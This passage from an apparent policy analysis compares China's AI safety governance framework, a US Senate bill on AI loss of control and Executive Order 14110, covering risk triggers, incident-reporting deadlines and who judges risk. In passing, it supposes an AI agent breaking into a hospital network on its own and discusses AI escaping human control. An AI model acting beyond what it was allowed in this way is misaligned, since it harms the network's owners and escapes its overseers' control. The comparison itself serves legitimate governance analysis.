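Sheehan and Singer stress that version 2.0 is not a binding regulation. Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement calls it a "technical document". Version 3.0 also consists of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

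China's framework makes recommendations, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into law. TC260 drafted a plan for standards within four months of version 1.0, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content are already in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. OhmyNews also mentions GB/Z 185-2026, a national document on agent identity, but the prefix "GB/Z" marks voluntary guidance.

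So far, little of this binding law deals with loss of control. China's binding AI rules have mainly controlled politically sensitive content. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and new guidelines on AI emergencies refer only briefly to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI also lists a discussion of experts' draft AI laws in October 2026, but such drafts have no legal force.

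In July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws and emergency systems to prevent malicious use, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

A general rule on cybersecurity may matter more for now. Since 1 November 2025, organisations that run networks in China have had to report cybersecurity incidents, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*. California gives developers 15 days. The Chinese deadlines depend on who runs the network and how severe the incident is, so a hospital would have to report a serious break-in whether a thief had told an AI agent to do it or the agent had acted on its own. The rule clearly requires the victim to report, but it is less clear that a developer would have to report an attack its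 agent made on someone else's network.

### Behaviour, capability and use

The Senate bill defines loss of control by a model's behaviour, but it imposes duties on a developer once the developer's model has used a certain amount of computation, even if the model has never acted against instructions. China's framework grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

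| | Senate bill | Executive Order 14110 | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Dangerous capabilities, with computation as a provisional test | Setting, intelligence and scale; for agents, also high-risk operations |
| Who judges | Energy Department tests the model but cannot fail it | Developer tests the model and reports to the government | Mainly developers and the regulators of each industry |
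| What follows | Testing and disclosure, with fines for refusing | Disclosure | Recommended safeguards according to five risk levels |
| Status | Not passed | Revoked in 2025 | Guidance |

The bill would not cover a small model that controls part of a power grid, because the model took too little computation to train, while the Chinese approach would probably give it a high grade. A huge model that a company was still testing would be more likely to fall under the bill than under the Chinese approach, since it might not yet have any use for a Chinese regulator to grade. Grading by use can also miss the risk in a task that looks harmless. An agent that collects hospital waiting times might get a low grade, and only the separate rule on high-risk operations would address the break-in.

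Letting each industry's regulator adapt the grades has an advantage because a hospital regulator knows more about hospitals than the Department of Energy does. But it may leave nobody responsible for a general-purpose agent that works across industries. A central testing programme avoids that gap and lets the government compare models, though it cannot test every use customers will find.

Neither text makes clear whose control matters. Sheehan and Singer observe that, for the Chinese Communist Party, AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 lists unlawful information that threatens ideological security among the risks of AI. A Chinese chatbot that truthfully answered a question on a banned subject would be breaking its operator's rules, which would also count as a loss of control under the Senate bill's definition.
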